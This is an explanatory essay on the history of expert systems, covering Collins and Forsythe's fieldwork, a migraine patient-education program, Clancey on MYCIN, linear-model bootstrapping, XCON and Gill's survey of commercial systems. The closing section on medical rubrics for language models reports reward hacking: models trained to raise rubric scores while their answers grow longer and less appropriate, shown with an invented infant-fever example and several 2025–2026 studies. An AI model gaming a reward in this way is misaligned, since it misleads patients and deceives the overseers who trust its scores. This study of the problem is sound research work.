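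Menzies proposed an experiment to compare methods of building expert systems. Developers would build programs for the same task either by analyzing the field thoroughly before the program handled any cases or by correcting errors as they appeared. They would record when they added or changed each piece of knowledge, and test how much known behavior each program could reproduce. The better method would produce more of the knowledge needed to reproduce that behavior, and sooner. If useful knowledge stopped changing soon after a program entered service, its dependence on context would matter little in practice. Menzies wanted skilled programmers who knew their tools to repeat the comparison on several similar tasks, so that one unusually good team or easy problem would not decide the result.

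## What did sociologists find when they watched these systems being built?

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the sociologist Harry Collins and the anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the people around expert systems, including the engineers who wrote the rules and the people who had to use the programs. Most research on these systems concerned the experts or the programs themselves. Collins concluded that users supply much of the knowledge a program appears to contain, and Forsythe that engineers put their own assumptions into programs without noticing.

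### Rules for growing a crystal

In his book *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins describes building an expert system to teach people to grow specialized semiconductor crystals. In one respect this was harder than MYCIN's task, because its users had to be able to grow a crystal afterwards, whereas a physician who consulted MYCIN needed only the name of a drug.

In one common method of growing crystals, a grower dips a seed crystal into molten material and slowly draws it upward, so that the melt freezes onto it. A hypothetical rule for this method is "If the crystal is getting too wide, raise the temperature slightly." A beginner has to recognize "too wide" and guess how much is "slightly". The rule's author could replace both phrases with numbers, but then the beginner would have to measure a crystal inside a hot furnace and know whether her furnace responds like the author's. People usually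 learn these things by working beside an experienced grower.

An expert system can use only what experts can say, and Collins argued that nobody can put everything a community knows into symbols. He did not think this made expert systems useless, because he saw them as tools for experts. An experienced grower could use the rule about width as a reminder, since she already knows what "too wide" looks like. But a program used this way would work better for experienced growers than for novices, who need more teaching.

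Collins later drew a distinction that weakens the crystal study as evidence. Some knowledge is tacit only because of relations between people. A grower may not mention a trick, for example, because nobody has asked or she would rather keep it to herself. Other knowledge would stay unspoken however those relations changed. Collins acknowledged that his 1990 book had not separated the two kinds. Better interviewing could recover the grower's trick, so the study does not establish how much of the missing knowledge could not be put into words.

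### Repair by users

Collins also argues that machines get their abilities from the way people fit them into social life. Users repair what goes into a machine and what comes out, usually without noticing, and then credit the machine with the result. One of his examples is the pocket calculator.

Suppose a woman who is 5 feet 6 inches tall needs her height in centimeters for a form. Her calculator does not accept feet and inches, so she works out that she is 66 inches tall, enters 66 × 2.54, and gets 167.64. She writes 168, because nobody's height is constant to a tenth of a millimeter. Most people would say the calculator had converted her height, although it did only the multiplication and she did the rest.

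MYCIN's users similarly had to judge how sick a patient was and, in McCarthy's cholera example, think of replacing lost fluids. Such repairs require the user to have knowledge that the program lacks, and they make the program look more capable than it is.

Repair does not explain MYCIN's score in the blinded test, however, because Stanford's faculty worked from the same written summaries as the program, and whoever wrote them helped both equally. A specialist advising by telephone also depends on the caller's description of the patient. But the specialist can ask what the caller means by a word or notice that the description does not make sense, while MYCIN could ask only the questions its builders had written.

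The claim about repair would be easy to test. Researchers could give the same program to users with more and less background knowledge and see how much worse the results were for those with less.

### Among the knowledge engineers

In *Studying Those Who Study Us*, Forsythe asks what designers of expert systems assume about users and knowledge. To find out, she observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. Roy summarizes her findings in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a short paper for a course on the history of computing. The engineers thought it was more or less obvious what knowledge is. They believed that experts have it and novices lack it, that all the useful knowledge is in the expert's head, that people reason by formal rules, and that knowledge is the same everywhere.

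The engineers' methods fitted these beliefs. If one person knows everything useful, an interview should be enough to collect it, and one expert can speak for a whole field. Roy reports that most of the systems relied on a single expert. The engineers did not watch experts at work, so they could not compare what an expert said with what she did.

Social scientists expect to find some of the knowledge in how people organize their work. For example, a doctor may rarely overlook a dangerous test result because the laboratory telephones her whenever it finds one. She might not mention the calls in an interview about diagnosis, and an engineer who only interviewed her would not know that the program needed a substitute for them.

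Forsythe also noticed that engineers systematically left things out when they described their own work. She connected this habit with the tendency of expert systems to "fall off the knowledge cliff", the brittleness that Lenat and Feigenbaum had described. She thought the builders' unspoken assumptions were partly to blame for this brittleness, which the builders considered a purely technical problem.

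MYCIN's builders fit her description only in part. They depended on a few physicians and on interviews, but they also argued among themselves about whether an expert can weigh a clue in isolation, and they denied that they were modeling how physicians think. Other builders had doubts too. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, point out that the usual approach assumes that the knowledge exists and that some expert can put it into words. They wanted methods for cases where this isn't true. They had worked on new ways to design computer chips, where there were no experts to interview because the methods were still being invented.

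Roy objects that Forsythe may have mistaken the effect of a tool for a belief, because engineers whose only format is the if-then rule will naturally talk about knowledge as if it were made of rules. He points out that others in artificial intelligence took a broader view. In 1993 Randall Davis, who had designed MYCIN's meta-rules, wrote with colleagues that a representation of knowledge is a surrogate for the real thing, and that choosing one commits its builder to a particular way of seeing the world.

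Clancey's analysis of MYCIN supports Roy on this point, because the specialists could not record their strategy in the rule format. But the two explanations are compatible, since people who work with a narrow tool for years may well come to believe in it. The pathology systems in Sydney, which laboratories used for years, are evidence against Roy's further conclusion that any system based on extracting and encoding an expert's knowledge is "doomed to failure".

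### What migraine patients wanted to know

Forsythe later joined a team at the University of Pittsburgh that was building a program to educate patients about migraine. The team included Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders. *Using ethnography to build a working system* (Forsythe, 1992) describes the first year of the three-year project. The program would take a patient's history before she saw the neurologist and explain the diagnosis and treatment afterward.

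Buchanan, Moore and colleagues (1995) report in *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* that neurologists had told them migraine patients needed textbook information about the condition's physiology, the drugs and their side effects. The neurologists had also confirmed the team's expectation that patients knew little about their condition. The team therefore planned a conventional tutoring program.

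To check these assumptions, fieldworkers spent 70 hours observing visits at seven neurology sites around Pittsburgh. They watched 78 patients, 29 of whom had headaches. They also interviewed 12 people with migraine outside the clinic, for about an hour each. From the visits and interviews they compiled a list of 166 things that people with migraine had wanted to know, and proposed that patients' concerns came in roughly this order:

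1. Is this something major, such as a stroke or a brain tumor?
2. How does it fit with what I know about my body and my life?
3. What will I have to do about it, and how will it affect my daily life?
4. Why is this happening to me?
5. What is a migraine anyway, and how does my drug work?

The topics the neurologists had recommended came last. Patients also knew a great deal about migraine, which they had learned from their own attacks rather than from textbooks.

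In the interviews, people often mentioned a fear that their migraines might kill them, but they tended not to ask their doctors about this. In *Necessary Reading*, Ferguson recalls Forsythe telling him that the doctors knew nobody dies of migraine, so they considered the question trivial and somehow discouraged patients from asking it. Several patients knew that they had survived every attack so far, but still feared during a severe one that this attack would be different.

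The neurologists were presumably right about physiology and drugs, but wrong about what their patients wanted to learn. More interviews with neurologists would have produced more of the same advice. Watching them at work would not have been enough either, because patients rarely brought up the fear during a visit.

### Reassurance as a rule

The team redesigned the program to address this fear for every patient, whether or not she mentioned it. A sample information sheet explains that migraines are very rarely life-threatening, and that the patient's normal physical examination makes bleeding or a tumor very unlikely.

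The program composed each sheet by working from goals, somewhat as MYCIN did. One goal was to relieve a patient's fear that she would have migraines forever. For a woman who had not reached menopause, the program could work toward this goal by printing that migraine often improves after menopause. If she then selected the question "Will I have migraine my whole life?", the program would already have recorded this goal as achieved, so it would choose a longer answer, which added that attacks often become less frequent as men and women get older.

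So the program counted the fear as relieved once it had printed a sentence about it, using the printed sentence as a proxy for reassuring the patient. A patient who asked the question anyway was probably still worried, so the program let her continue and gave her a different answer. But it could not detect worry in a patient who read the sheet and asked nothing.

### Who spoke for the patients

Buchanan and colleagues, including Forsythe, present the redesign as a success for fieldwork. Ferguson quotes and summarizes a separate essay on the same project in which Forsythe is more critical. The team had two physicians from the migraine clinic but none of its nurses, who spent more time with patients and had more experience educating them.

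Four other members of the team had migraines themselves. They told Forsythe privately about the pain and fear of their attacks and about how little medicine had helped. But in meetings they spoke only as professionals and did not contradict the physicians, so the team let the physicians speak for patients, though neither physician had migraines.

Forsythe also writes that the builders systematically excluded the possibility that many women's migraines were related to domestic violence, although the interviews suggested that they were. One of the program's screens lists 12 possible headache triggers in a patient's surroundings, including air-conditioned rooms and tight neckties but not other people.

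This is a serious charge, but the evidence for it is limited. The team interviewed only eight women outside the clinic, too few to show that many women's migraines are related to violence, and even if they are, violence may not be the cause. Still, the team could have added a question about violence without settling the matter. It acted on the interviews when they revealed a fear of dying, which a doctor could answer with a sentence of reassurance, but it did not act on what they suggested about violence.

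### What the program required of the clinic

People at the clinic also had to change how they worked for the program to function. Before it could explain anything, a doctor or another staff member had to enter the diagnosis and the prescription. Buchanan and colleagues were still experimenting with ways to record these. A doctor could shorten the history by removing questions, but the program relied on the answers. Without a patient's age and sex, for example, it could not determine whether to leave out warnings about pregnancy.

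Patients had to fit their experience into check boxes. The program turned their answers into a summary for the medical chart, under headings like "aggravating factors" and "prodromata" (early signs of an attack). The summary was meant to save the doctor time. It also put the patient's account into the neurologists' terms, although the fieldwork had found that patients did not use the neurologists' categories for drugs.

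Whitley (1990), in *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains*, describes a similar problem more generally. Developers traditionally treat a field as if it were formal, then keep running into difficulties caused by its informal features. They can try to make the program cope with these, or they can get people to work more formally. The migraine team did some of each.

Sixteen people tried the program, three of them in connection with a visit to a neurologist. Everyone said it was worth the trouble. Fifteen learned something new, and 12 learned something they would not have asked their doctor about. One said the information had "changed my life". But only nine expected it to help them manage their headaches better, and six said the program's questions had missed something their doctor needed to know.

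An interviewer sat beside each patient and gave her just enough help to continue when questions came up. Collins describes this sort of repair, and patients at an ordinary clinic might not get it. The team acknowledged that it had measured patients' opinions and not their health. The trial also provides little evidence about how the program would affect a visit, because the neurologist read the summaries only after examining the patients.

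### Clancey reconsiders MYCIN

By this time Clancey had changed his mind about what MYCIN's rules were. As a student, he had labeled his printout of them "What Mycin Knows". Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, suggests a more accurate label: "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The new label attributes the knowledge to three doctors and the representations to the people who wrote the rules. Clancey says it took him more than a decade to realize that having a representation is not the same as having knowledge.

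Clancey argues that the transfer view hides what the builders contributed. It treats knowledge engineers, he writes, like priests who receive the word from experts above, add nothing, and hand it down to ordinary people as commandments. But MYCIN's programmers spent much of 1975 to 1977 designing and testing ways for the program to reason about several cultures taken from the same part of the body at different times. In doing so, they formulated new concepts and causal models, and Clancey now thinks this amounted to taking part in medical science.

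The same view led the group to assume that whatever users knew was incomplete and naive, so it designed explanations to run only from the program to the user. The migraine team began with the same assumption about its patients. Clancey came to see an explanation as something both sides work out together, and thought a rule base could belong to everyone who uses it.

He also revised some of his earlier technical advice. He had treated "concept broadening", the gradual widening of a term like "significant", as a problem that better design might prevent. By 1993, he thought it happened whenever people changed a rule base. He had also looked for the objective justification of each rule, but now he wanted a record of what had been wrong with the previous version and how people had been using it, linked to a library of cases. Ripple-down rules provide part of this, because they store the case that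 prompted each correction.

Clancey adds that writing down more of the conditions can make a program worse. NEOMYCIN had a general rule to ask broad questions before narrow ones, such as asking whether a patient is a compromised host before asking about particular causes. A builder could spell out when this is a good idea, for example when the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. But then the program needs data on how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it will not apply the rule in any situation the builder left out, even if the rule would have helped there.

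Clancey still thought that strategy, structure and support were the right distinctions for analyzing a rule base, but he would have taught with MYCIN differently. Before building GUIDON, he would have given students the original program and challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic, then explain why it had failed. The idea is promising because people often find it easier to criticize a rule than to state one, but Clancey presents it only as something he wishes he had done.

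### The builders' replies

Many builders could accept most of what Collins and Forsythe described without seeing it as a fault. Menzies quotes Easterbrook, who argues that knowledge acquisition produces a model of a field that "need not resemble any mental model used by the expert". If so, an engineer who adds her own concepts is doing her job, and the program should be judged by whether it works. Some later knowledge engineers described their work as a creative process of constructing knowledge with experts. They aimed to support experts rather than replace them, which is close to Collins's view of the programs as tools.

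Buchanan responded to Forsythe by working with her. In *Nontechnical problems in knowledge engineering*, Forsythe and Buchanan (1992) warn that people with technical training may find it harder to recognize a project's nontechnical problems.

The argument from performance is a better answer to the Dreyfuses than to Forsythe, because it depends on who judges the performance. If the migraine team had built its original tutoring program and asked a panel of neurologists to rate it, as the MYCIN group had asked specialists to rate prescriptions, the panel would probably have approved, since the program would have contained what neurologists had recommended. But it would still have left out the patients' main question.

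An observer who follows a single project can find a mistake like this, which nobody on the team had thought to test for, and trace how it got into the design. She cannot tell how common such mistakes are, because she sees only the laboratories that let her in and chooses which of many conversations to report. Fieldwork also does not show whether correcting the mistake helps. To learn that, the Pittsburgh team would have had to give some patients the program that the neurologists first suggested and others the redesigned one, then compare the two groups' headaches months later.

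## When is an imperfect stand-in good enough?

The neurologists' textbook topics were a poor stand-in for what migraine patients wanted to know. But a program can leave out most of an expert's understanding and still get good results. Psychologists have often found that a simple formula predicts outcomes better than experts do, though it contains even less expert understanding than MYCIN's rules did. In some studies, the psychologists built the formula only from the experts' own decisions.

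### Copying a judge without her bad days

In judgmental bootstrapping, a judge rates many cases and researchers fit a linear formula to her ratings. The formula, which multiplies each fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results, then replaces the judge. Building it doesn't require knowing how the cases turned out. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice president, about how judges rate corn.

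Suppose a doctor rates four patients' risk of relapse from 0 to 10. Two have relapsed before and two have not, and their records are otherwise identical. She gives the two who have relapsed 8 and 4, and the other two 5 and 1. The formula that best fits her ratings gives each patient the average for their group, which is 6 for those who have relapsed and 3 for the others.

The doctor rated one patient with an earlier relapse (4) below one without (5), perhaps because she was tired. The formula cannot do this. If earlier relapses predict later ones, the formula will rank patients better than she does, even though it was fitted only to her ratings.

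But the formula also leaves out anything useful that it can't represent. Maybe the doctor gave one patient an 8 because he had stopped taking his medicine, which was not in his record. The formula copies her consistent mistakes too. If she adds two points for every patient with a tattoo, for no good reason, and tattoos are in the record, the formula will also add those points.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their formulas

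Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the method on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Psychologists believed that the pattern among the scores mattered more than the individual scores, so a formula that only adds scores should have been at a disadvantage.

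The table shows how strongly the ratings and the formulas correlated with the diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

| | Psychologists' own ratings | Formulas fitted to the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 29 averaged together | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the psychologists they copied. (Dawes reports 26, but Goldberg's table has 25.) None of the other four did noticeably worse. When Goldberg built each formula from only 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, the formulas still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

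He used an equation to separate what a formula gains from what it loses. For the typical psychologist, it works out as follows:

1. The best possible weighting of the 11 scores has a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses. The psychologist's implicit weighting resembles the best one to the extent of 0.68. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31.
2. The psychologist does not apply her own weighting consistently. Her ratings have a correlation of only 0.77 with the formula that copies them, which reduces her accuracy to 0.31 × 0.77, or about 0.24.
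3. She gets some of this back, about 0.05, because she notices useful patterns that a weighted sum misses.
4. That brings her to about 0.29. Goldberg measured 0.28, and the small difference arises because the inputs are averages over 29 people.

The formula gained about 0.07 from consistency and lost about 0.05 by ignoring patterns. It would be less accurate than a psychologist who was more consistent or better at using patterns.

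The bottom row of the table supports this explanation. Averaging 29 people's ratings already cancels most of their random errors, and the formula fitted to that average did slightly worse than the average itself. The average of all 29 also did better than the typical formula, which suggests that anyone who can afford a panel of judges should use one.

The evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Goldberg labels only three of the seven groups of patients "uncontaminated", presumably because whoever diagnosed them had not seen the questionnaire scores. In two of these, with 77 and 42 patients, the typical formula did better than the typical psychologist. In the third, with 181 patients, the psychologist did better, at 0.20 to the formula's 0.13. If the label means what it seems to, the cleanest data show no overall advantage for the formulas. In every group the correct answer was another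 clinician's diagnosis, so the study did not test whether using the formulas would have helped patients recover.

### Random weights did almost as well

Goldberg thought a formula worked by extracting a judge's sound policy from her inconsistent behavior. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by replacing the judges' weights with random ones, drawn 10,000 times for each task. They put all the facts on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should count for or against the outcome, so only the sizes of the weights were random. They also tried giving every fact the same weight.

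| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

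The five tasks are not independent, because both groups predicting grades judged the same 90 students. The judges' correlation of 0.19 with faculty ratings rests on only 23 of the 111 students in that study. Still, equal weights beat the judges and their copies on all five tasks, and random weights roughly matched the copies.

The judges' particular weights therefore added little. Changing the weights in a weighted sum has little effect on the scores. If two facts are unrelated, scores that count the first double still correlate at 0.80 with scores that count the second double. Rounding MYCIN's certainty factors similarly had little effect on its advice.

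Dawes concludes that people are good at picking out which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and gave an overall rating of severity. The ratings had virtually no relationship to how long the patients survived, but the recorded features did predict survival when a statistical formula combined them.

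This is fairly good news for knowledge engineers, because an expert who can only say what to look for has already supplied much of what a formula needs. But the expert has to list the right facts. The soybean pathologist's stated rules weighted the signs equally within each of two groups, much as Dawes would recommend, but equal weighting could not make up for signs that did not distinguish one leaf disease from another.

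Each fact also has to count in the right direction, and that direction has to stay the same whatever the other facts are. The pneumonia records would have made asthma count in favor of sending a patient home, when it should count against it.

### What the formulas do not excuse

Bootstrapping improves on a judge only to the extent that her errors are random. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula fitted to their decisions will reproduce it. Averaging more judges does not remove the misconception, and their agreement will make it look better supported.

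The comparisons also used only information that somebody had already coded. Dawes writes that he could find no study in which clinical judgment beat a statistical formula when both used the same coded facts. A doctor at the bedside has information beyond those facts, which may or may not help her judgment more than her inconsistency hurts it, depending on the task.

Whether a formula outperforms the expert it copies can depend on how its inputs are coded. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, based on five financial ratios. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, against 72% for formulas that copied their judgments, and Libby concluded that this copying, known as bootstrapping, had failed. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the new formulas beat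 the loan officers they copied. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

Critics objected that correlation does not measure how harmful different mistakes are. Dawes replied that admissions committees only need to rank applicants, so correlation suits them. For psychiatric diagnosis, he complained that the critics had not specified the harms. His first reply is reasonable, but the second does not help anyone choosing antibiotics, where leaving meningitis untreated is plainly worse than giving an unnecessary dose, even if nobody has quantified the difference.

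A formula that is better on average can still make mistakes that any clinician would catch. Dawes knew of a Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor that tried a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis, then dropped it because it made "obvious errors". The hospital would have done better to let clinicians overrule the formula, but only when an error was obvious. If they overruled it whenever they felt unsure, they would bring back the inconsistency that the formula had removed.

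Predicting an outcome is also easier than guiding people toward it. One of Dawes's formulas for marital happiness was the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. Among 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy ones fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy ones did. The formula is an excellent proxy, but an unhappy couple probably could not have repaired their marriage by meeting a weekly quota for lovemaking. Even keeping count can affect a marriage. In a later study, one participant decided to divorce after noticing that she was fighting more often than making love.

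### XCON

An expert system has to recommend something, so it needs more than a good ranking. The usual example of a commercial system that did this is XCON, first called R1. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) describes how it configured VAX-11 computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. A typical VAX had about 90 components, and customers' orders were often incomplete or inconsistent. The program worked out what to add or replace, then drew diagrams showing where the components went and how they connected. Digital had earlier tried and failed to write conventional programs for this task.

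Unlike MYCIN, XCON worked forward, starting from the order and building the configuration step by step. Suppose an order includes a disk drive but no cable for it. One rule adds the cable. If the drive does not fit in the cabinet, another rule adds a second cabinet, which may need its own power supply. McDermott reports that the program's rules were enough to determine what to do at each step, so it rarely had to search through alternatives.

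The rule about the cable is hardly a proxy, because engineers designed the drive to need a cable and someone at Digital could look up the specification. When the rules were wrong, a technician trying to assemble the computer would soon find out.

Digital's manufacturing organization had used the program regularly since January 1980. This is better evidence than a panel's approval, because a factory that kept receiving impossible configurations would have had good reason to stop using it. Regular use does not show how much money the program saved, though. Digital credited it with large savings, but such claims depend on the company's own estimate of what its orders would have cost without it. Much of the popular literature on such systems came from people who were promoting them. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, 1988) collects success stories from business and government, which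 its foreword describes as "twenty good yarns".

XCON's knowledge was easy to check but kept changing. New products needed new rules, and the rule base grew from hundreds to thousands. Digital could afford to pay people to maintain the rules because the company configured computers every day.

### What happened to the early commercial systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert Systems*, followed up by telephone on a subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalog. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, but about a third were still thriving.

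Gill concludes that failures to meet technical or economic goals do not explain the short lives of many of these systems. He found four main reasons instead:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The move from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organization's priorities changed.

All four reasons concern organization, not missing expertise or cost. This is a serious problem for explaining the decline of expert systems mainly by what their rules left out. But two of the reasons are more closely tied to expertise than they look. If a system stops being useful when its developers leave, some of the knowledge that kept it working was in the developers and not in the rules. MYCIN also lost its physicians shortly before work on it ended. Users may likewise reject a program because its advice is subtly wrong, even if it passed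 its builders' technical tests.

The survey also started from systems already listed in a catalog of commercial applications, so it probably missed many that failed earlier, perhaps for technical reasons.

Expert systems that gave good advice were sometimes abandoned anyway. Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok (2002) describe a group that adopted an expert system because its decisions about packaging were prone to costly errors. The program did so well that the group stopped working out solutions together and met only to approve the program's. The group then gave up the program and went back to its old way of working. *Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996), a follow-up to Gill's earlier survey, found that long-term use was related to how a system changed its users' tasks, in ways that would be predicted by research on how features of a job affect motivation. An accurate program can still take away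 the part of the job that people liked.

At a meeting recorded by the Computer History Museum, several of the industry's pioneers later suggested business reasons for its decline as well: poor management, the way companies earned revenue, a lack of standards and the complexity of the products. They had an interest in explanations that did not blame the technology, although complexity is partly a technical problem. They added that existing products and services had absorbed many of the techniques, so rule bases did not disappear along with the companies that sold them.

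### Conditions that favor a rule base

The cases suggest five conditions under which a rule base can be good enough without an expert's understanding:

1. The facts that matter fit into a vocabulary that somebody can write down in advance.
2. Correct practice changes slowly.
3. People find out quickly when the program is wrong.
4. Most of its mistakes are cheap.
5. Someone who knows enough to overrule the program is in a position to do so.

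XCON met most of these conditions. Digital's parts had names and specifications, assembly exposed errors, and a missing cable was only a nuisance. XCON failed the second condition, stable knowledge, because Digital's products kept changing. Bobrow and colleagues considered direct programming in Lisp, the simplest way to build such a system, appropriate when the knowledge base was small and rarely needed changing. XCON's was large and changed often, yet the system remained useful because Digital kept paying for corrections. Pathology laboratories kept their systems useful more cheaply by having their own experts add rules. Quick feedback can therefore compensate for unstable knowledge if somebody keeps acting on it, but the abandoned systems Gill studied show how easily that stops.

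Drug alerts are a harder test. Many hospitals have software that checks each prescription against rules about allergies, doses and other drugs, and warns the doctor if something looks wrong. MYCIN's tetracycline rule would make a typical alert, and it would be safer as an alert than it was in MYCIN because a doctor with a good reason could override the warning.

So alerts clearly meet the fifth condition, and they do fairly well on the first, because drugs and allergies have standard codes. The reason for a prescription is harder to code, so a warning about two interacting drugs may be pointless if the doctor combined them on purpose and is already monitoring the patient.

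Doctors override a large share of these alerts, but that alone does not show whether the rules are bad or the doctors' judgment is working. A doctor may override a sound warning because she has already dealt with the risk. But most warnings in the Sydney group's thyroid test were needless, and a doctor who sees warnings like that all day may start dismissing them without reading them. She would then no longer be checking for the program's mistakes.

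Feedback is the weakest condition here. When a doctor overrides an alert and the patient is fine, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or the patient was lucky. When she follows an alert, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. One needless alert takes only a few seconds, but after a thousand of them a doctor may miss an important one. A count of overrides doesn't show which warnings mattered, so a hospital would have to review a sample of overridden and accepted warnings, ask doctors for their reasons soon afterward, and check what happened to the patients.

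## Do criteria that experts write for today's AI models show the same gap?

Hospital drug alerts still follow rules that people wrote. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from enormous amounts of text. But experts still write criteria for them, often as a rubric, a list that a person or another program uses to score an answer.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a prominent example of grading AI models with expert-written criteria. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, about 11 on average. Some criteria add points for what an answer should contain, and others subtract points for what it should avoid. A language model usually grades the answers,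 because having doctors read every one would be slow and expensive.

MYCIN's builders had to supply every medical fact the program used. A leading model in late 2026 can discuss most common illnesses in detail before anyone shows it a rubric, so experts who write one only have to describe a good answer to a particular question, though that can still be hard.

### Using the score to train a model

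Developers also use rubric scores to change how a model behaves. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. The model generates 16 answers to the same question.
2. A second model, the grader, checks each answer against a rubric written for that question.
3. A formula divides the points for the criteria the answer met by the total points available.
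4. Training adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, then moves on to other questions.

This is reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. In a version that worked slightly better, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall mark from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training. A model trained on the grader's overall marks, with no rubric, scored 23.9%. A model trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained with rubrics that another model had written from good reference answers scored about the same, 35.9%.

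Rubrics clearly helped by this measure, but the test also used rubrics. The main results relied on the same grader in training and testing, so the models could have improved partly by suiting that grader. On a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, which gives more independent evidence, rubric training beat training without a rubric by up to 7% in relative terms, so some of the gain was real.

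### Omission and exploitation

MYCIN executed its rules, so its advice lacked whatever they left out, but nothing in the program searched for those gaps. Training a model on a rubric score, however, pushes it toward whatever raises the score, including behavior the experts forgot to penalize. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without the model knowing the rubric or intending anything. If longer answers happen to meet more criteria, training will make the answers longer.

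(The researchers discussed here study reward hacking as a problem of training language models. The comparison with expert systems is an inference, not something they claim.)

An invented example shows how a score can rise while the answers get worse. A parent writes that her six-week-old baby has a fever, which at that age needs urgent medical attention. The rubric has six criteria, and the model could give three different answers.

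| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care now | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists warning signs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Discusses feeding and fluids | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Discusses fever medicine | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains common causes of fever | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 7 (47%) | 10 (67%) | 15 (100%) |

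Answer A is three sentences long and sends the parent to a doctor. Answer B is thorough about everything except the need to see a doctor. Answer C tells her to go, but only after two pages of other advice, and it gives a dose of medicine ten times too high. Answer A is best for the baby but has the lowest score, so training would move the model away from it.

Answer B wins by collecting points on minor criteria. Making the first criterion worth 9 points would prevent this. But no change of points would put Answer A ahead of Answer C, because C meets every criterion that A does. To rank A above C, the rubric's writers would have to think of new criteria about where the advice appears and whether the dose is right.

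Real rubrics can create similar incentives. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning.

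### Higher scores, worse answers

The same researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and scored it in two ways. Coverage was its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness was its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept this second set out of training.

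Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. It damaged something the model could already do, which is worse than leaving a gap. The model's answers became about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Length was not the whole problem, since shortening the answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness.

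The researchers got better results by sorting the criteria into a few groups and giving credit for a group only if an answer met all of its criteria. They also gave each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that canceled its credit. Appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage 35.0, but appropriateness was still far below its level before any training.

This experiment trained the model on rubrics from an automated collection, so it does not show that physicians' criteria make a bad reward. The decline showed up when the model was graded on physicians' criteria, partly because nobody had trained it to meet them.

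In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes of misleading scores, one of which is a grader that applies the rubric badly. They trained a model with either a weak or a strong grader and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. With the weak grader, the share of newly earned medical credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common grading error was giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.

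The other cause is the rubric. On medical questions, the panel preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

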